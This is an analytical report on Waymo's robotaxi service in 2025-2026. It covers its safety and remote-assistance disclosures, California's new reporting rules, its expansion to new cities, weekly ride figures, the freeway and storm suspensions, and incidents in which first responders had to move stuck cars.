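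TechCrunch's *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* was similarly careful to attribute the safety claim, reporting that Mawakana "maintained" that Waymo was safer than the typical human driver. In her February 2026 newsletter about Waymo, Korosec reported more than four million miles and 400,000 rides a week but left out the crash comparison.

Mawakana was more critical of other companies. Asked which of them were making roads safer, she said she did not know, "because they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets" (O'Kane, 2025, *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says*). She argued that companies must be transparent to earn their place on the road. Waymo has a good claim to meet that standard on crashes and mileage.

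### How often the cars need help

Waymo has been less open about remote assistance. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions each, including how often their vehicles need help from remote staff. All seven refused to answer that question, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office on the companies' responses.

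Waymo's crash figures measure the performance of the cars and the remote staff together, so they do not show how much the cars depend on people. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice and that its cars are truly autonomous, but an audit of procedures does not show how often the cars request help.

In her 20 February newsletter on Waymo's defense of its remote staff, Korosec reported that the agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Separate Event Response Teams, all based in the United States, deal with collisions, police, passengers and towing.

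The numbers she reported can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is less than two minutes per ride, even if every agent is always busy, so people are not guiding the cars for most of a typical trip. But that time could be spent on one long request or many short ones, and a few difficult rides could take up much of it.

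Markey's report adds that half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are overseas, and that they need a local driver's license but not an American one. Messages between the cars and the overseas workers take an average of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for workers in the United States. The report treats this delay as a serious risk on weak evidence. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, in which the car keeps control.

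A school bus incident in the report shows more clearly that mistakes by remote staff can affect safety even when they never touch the controls. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo had told Markey that its system can reject workers' suggestions, but in this case it did not.

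In her issue of 3 April, Korosec argued that remote assistance concerns the whole industry, and that Waymo attracts the most attention because it operates in the most cities. She warned the companies that "silence will not defuse the matter," and noted that Markey wanted NHTSA to investigate and was preparing legislation. The seven refusals support her argument, and so does Tesla's answer, since Tesla allows remote workers to take direct control as a last resort. But Waymo was the only company with remote assistance staff overseas, so some of the criticism applies to it in particular.

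### California's new reports and citations

Regulators can require information that companies will not volunteer. California's DMV expanded its requirements in April 2026, in two sets of rules totaling about 100 pages. Korosec spent several days discussing them with engineers and policy staff at autonomous vehicle companies, few of whom wanted to speak publicly. She reported in her 1 May issue that everyone she spoke to in the industry called the new data requirements "burdensome."

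The rules abolish the annual disengagement report, in which companies listed the times a human driver had to take over because of a technical failure or a safety concern. Companies applied different standards, so their numbers were not comparable. A company whose test drivers took over sooner could look worse than one whose drivers waited. Companies must now report a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure," roughly a malfunction that affects the system's ability to drive. Insiders told Korosec that this measure was imperfect but clearer. None of the requirements she described would show how often a car requests help from remote staff.

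Companies must also update their first-responder plans every year, give first responders access to manual controls and provide a two-way communication link with a response time of 30 seconds. Korosec polled her readers about the rules. Among those who chose to answer, about 41% said the rules hit the mark, 31% said they were not restrictive enough and 27.6% said they went too far.

Korosec's "Why not both?" is still a good answer to the insiders who valued the data from police citations more than fines. They have a reasonable point, because the DMV can use a pattern of violations to restrict a permit, and losing access to freeways would probably cost Waymo far more than traffic tickets. But the data's usefulness is no reason to rule out fines. The data will also be incomplete, since a violation is recorded only if an officer sees it and decides to write it up.

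## Expansion and what happened on the road

Waymo ran driverless passenger service in five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 and in fifteen by late October 2026. The table's San Francisco and Los Angeles dates match Waymo announcements listed in a complaint to the CPUC (2026). The February and April 2026 dates come from Waymo's launch posts.

| Date | City | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Phoenix | Driverless rides open to the public |
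| August 2023 | San Francisco | State approval for paid driverless rides at all hours |
| November 2024 | Los Angeles | Service open to everyone |
| March 2025 | Austin | Rides through Uber's app |
| June 2025 | Atlanta | Rides through Uber's app |
| January 2026 | Miami | First public riders |
| February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | First public riders |
| April 2026 | Nashville | First public riders, in the eleventh city |
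| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | First public riders |
| By October 2026 | Las Vegas | First public riders |

When Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, it said the money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By the end of October it had opened in only nine, all in the United States.

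### What counts as a launch

Headlines about a "new city" can refer to any of four stages. Waymo first announces a city, then maps and tests there, then gradually admits riders, and finally lets anyone with the app order a car. Toronto is at the first stage, and Waymo hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028. In Germany, Waymo planned to begin mapping and testing with specialist drivers within weeks of its August announcement, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

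The later stages can take months. Korosec (2025), in *Waymo’s robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*, reported plans for Detroit, Las Vegas and San Diego. Waymo took its first public riders in San Diego ten months later and opened to everyone there on 14 October 2026. A week after that, it was still admitting riders gradually in Las Vegas, in a 24-square-mile area, and had not opened in Detroit. In San Antonio, almost eight months passed between the first public riders and full opening.

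Sources disagree even on how many cities Waymo serves. After the September launches, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. In mid-November, Aguilar Prieto reported 13 operating areas and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported 15 metropolitan areas. The counts probably differ partly because sources group neighboring cities differently. The Star's August figure of 15 cities probably included places still in testing, since only 11 had public rides at the time.

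### Half a million rides a week

Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from 250,000 in April 2025 to more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The published figure has barely changed since. Alphabet gave no weekly count on its July or October earnings calls, although Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors about the Ojai's first public riders. On 17 November a Waymo spokesperson put the number at "over half a million."

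That is about half of Waymo's target. Mawakana told Korosec in October 2025 that people should expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026 (*Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*). FutureSearch thinks this is very unlikely, though it estimates the true weekly figure in November was between 550,000 and 700,000.

Some of the evidence for that estimate is weak. FutureSearch cites a 16% larger fleet, but it compares a June recall of fifth-generation cars with a November recall that apparently covered both generations. It also cites weekly driverless miles, which rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, but more miles do not necessarily mean more rides. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used CPUC data to show that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the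 second but provided 3% fewer rides. Nearly half of those miles had no rider aboard.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, up from a previous weekly peak of 330,400 in April. California therefore provided about two-thirds of Waymo's rides in the spring, and all its other cities provided roughly 170,000 a week. If ridership in those cities held steady, Waymo's national total in September was about 530,000 rides a week. To reach a million a week with California at its September level, Waymo would need nearly four times as many rides elsewhere.

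### Korosec's case for freeways

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. According to AP's *Waymo Is Officially Hitting the Highway*, the rollout was gradual in Los Angeles but covered the whole peninsula south of San Francisco from the start.

Korosec wrote that week in TechCrunch's *The robotaxi expansion that really matters* that Waymo seemed to announce a new city every day, but that freeways were the more important expansion. She called them the "concrete and asphalt connective tissue" of sprawling metropolitan areas. Without them, a robotaxi is useful for short trips across a neighborhood but a poor choice for crossing the region or getting to a distant airport.

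Travel time is a large part of this argument. Riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow trips across town before Waymo gained freeway access, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo projected that freeways could cut ride times by up to 50%, according to nharada's summary of its announcement in *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service to Freeways*.

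Korosec's unnamed source claims that a Waymo takes up to 30% longer than a human driver. This claim is also untested, because nobody appears to have published measured travel times. On some trips, the choice of road may affect travel time more than cautious driving does. For example, if a freeway halves the travel time, the same trip takes twice as long on surface streets.

Waymo's suspension of freeway trips in 2026 was a rough test of how much they matter to riders. The company took its cars off freeways on 19 May, according to EVwire's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis and pulls them from highways*, and gradually restored the trips from late July. Hubbard had suggested that the pause might explain a fall in California ridership, and that trips should become more frequent and longer once it ended. Weekly rides fell from the April peak to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and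 August, then jumped in September. The average passenger trip lengthened from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third.

This fits Korosec's argument but does not prove it. Freeway trips were already returning in August, and summer demand may have been lower anyway. Hubbard also thinks a larger service area and airport trips may have lengthened the average trip. Even in July and August, Waymo's weekly California rides were about 87% of their April peak, so most customers could evidently manage without freeways.

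Korosec's comparison with new cities is better supported. In April, the nine cities outside California together provided only about half as many rides as California, and one of the nine was Phoenix, Waymo's oldest market. Expanding an existing service can also add more territory than opening a new one. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five existing markets, about ten times the area it served in Las Vegas.

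Adding freeways was more valuable than adding another city, but harder than expected. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts wonder why the roads that were supposed to be easiest for automated cars now seem the hardest. One likely reason is that freeways are simple only while traffic flows normally. When a crew closes a lane, a car travelling at freeway speed has less time to recognize the closure and fewer safe places to stop if its software is uncertain. California's ban took effect one day before the first anniversary of the freeway service.

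### The pauses of May 2026

In late May 2026, around the time of the freeway suspension, Waymo also stopped service in Atlanta, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because its cars were struggling with heavy rain and flooded roads. It also suspended service in Austin and Nashville as Korosec was about to send her newsletter, TechCrunch's *Robotaxi reality check*. The freeway suspension affected San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, where the cars kept running on surface streets. The two problems had restricted or stopped service in ten of Waymo's eleven cities.

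Korosec concluded that "the arrival of robotaxis is conditional." She did not expect this to last forever, but she warned that a company's work is not finished when it launches commercially. She wrote that with every new city or capability, Waymo discovers a new edge case, an unusual situation that its software handles poorly.

Koopman makes a similar argument in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*. Getting the first hundred robotaxis running takes 99% of the effort, he jokes, and expanding to a national fleet takes "the other 99%." A small fleet can avoid many of the problems a large one must deal with every day, such as bad weather, road construction and local emergencies.

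"Conditional" is a good description, but the idea that every expansion brings a new edge case is less convincing. Heavy rain and road construction are ordinary, and NHTSA's 2024 investigation had already included Waymo's trouble with construction zones. Freeways made this existing weakness more dangerous because the cars were traveling faster and workers were close to the lanes.

On 18 November Waymo paused service in San Francisco, one of its oldest markets, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One car blocked the intersection of Oak and Cole Streets. The jams occurred even though Waymo said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before the pause (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*).

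Waymo acted earlier when the next storm approached. It announced on Sunday 22 November that it would stop all Bay Area rides at 4 a.m. the next day, citing forecasts of severe rain and unusually high tides. San Francisco officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, and Mayor Daniel Lurie welcomed the decision, according to ABC Audio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Service began returning gradually on 25 November. Stopping early kept cars out of floodwater but left riders without service for two days of a holiday week.

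### When a car gets stuck

When a Waymo's automated driving system cannot determine how to proceed, the car stops and sends a request for remote assistance. If an agent's answer doesn't get the car moving, Waymo can send its own roadside crew. A police officer or firefighter who needs the car out of the way sooner can contact Waymo, disengage the automated driving system and drive the car by hand.

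Waymo declined to tell Senator Markey how often its cars need help, but its California reports include some of this data. Hubbard counted 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third-quarter reports, about four for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the second quarter. Most of these stops probably caused little trouble, but the figures don't show how long each one lasted or whether the car was blocking anyone.

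The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 overwhelmed this system. A fire at a substation cut power to a large part of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm before crossing. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests had delayed the agents' answers. Cars waited in the street and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. The company later said it would give its cars information about power outages so they could proceed more decisively.

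In TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, Sean O'Kane identified at least six cases in which first responders had to move a Waymo. In Redwood City, California, the highway patrol had told drivers to turn around, but a Waymo could not. A Waymo employee asked that officers drive the car away and arrange transportation for its passenger. O'Kane pointed out that public employees were doing this work even though Waymo has its own roadside assistance team.

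He drew on public records, body camera footage and interviews, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site. Six is therefore a minimum, and Waymo has not disclosed the total. The company replied that it had trained more than 30,000 first responders worldwide to deal with its cars. The training probably helps officers move a car faster, but it does not address O'Kane's objection that they should not have to move it.

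After a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance, which had to find another route. An officer in contact with Waymo needed nearly a minute to disengage the system and drive the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes, and police said it had no serious consequences.

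The Austin Chronicle reported that firefighters and police on Nueces Street spent several minutes using hand signals to try to get Waymos to continue south. The cars moved only after the responders contacted remote assistance. This failure is more worrying than a car stopping at an unfamiliar obstacle, because emergency workers routinely direct traffic by hand.

### Whether the risk is growing

Some city officials believe Waymo's performance has worsened. In April 2026, officials from San Francisco and Austin told NHTSA in a private meeting that the cars were "freezing" during incidents, according to AI Directory. San Francisco officials described "backsliding" after earlier improvements, with cars frequently blocking fire station exits. By the time of the Chronicle's report, Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 incidents involving automated vehicles since 2023.

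The number of incidents can rise without each mile becoming riskier. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* made this point about more than 60 San Francisco fire department reports on Cruise and Waymo in 2023, arguing that such counts need to be divided by how much the cars drive. Suppose a fault occurs once every ten million miles. It would occur about every five weeks in a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in the fall of 2025, and about every twelve days at six million miles a week, even though the software was no worse.

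Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, despite driving more miles. Hubbard calculated a rate of 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. Collisions per ride also fell by about 29%, so the additional miles driven without passengers don't fully explain the lower rate. These figures include even minor contact but, like Waymo's own safety data, leave out incidents without a collision. They also end before the November freeway incidents.

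News reports and bystanders' videos can reveal kinds of failure, such as a car ignoring an officer's hand signals. But people rarely record a car that behaves normally, so these sources cannot show whether the cars are handling emergencies or construction zones worse than before. Waymo's own pauses in service also indicate its current limits, which at the end of November 2026 still included freeways and severe storms.
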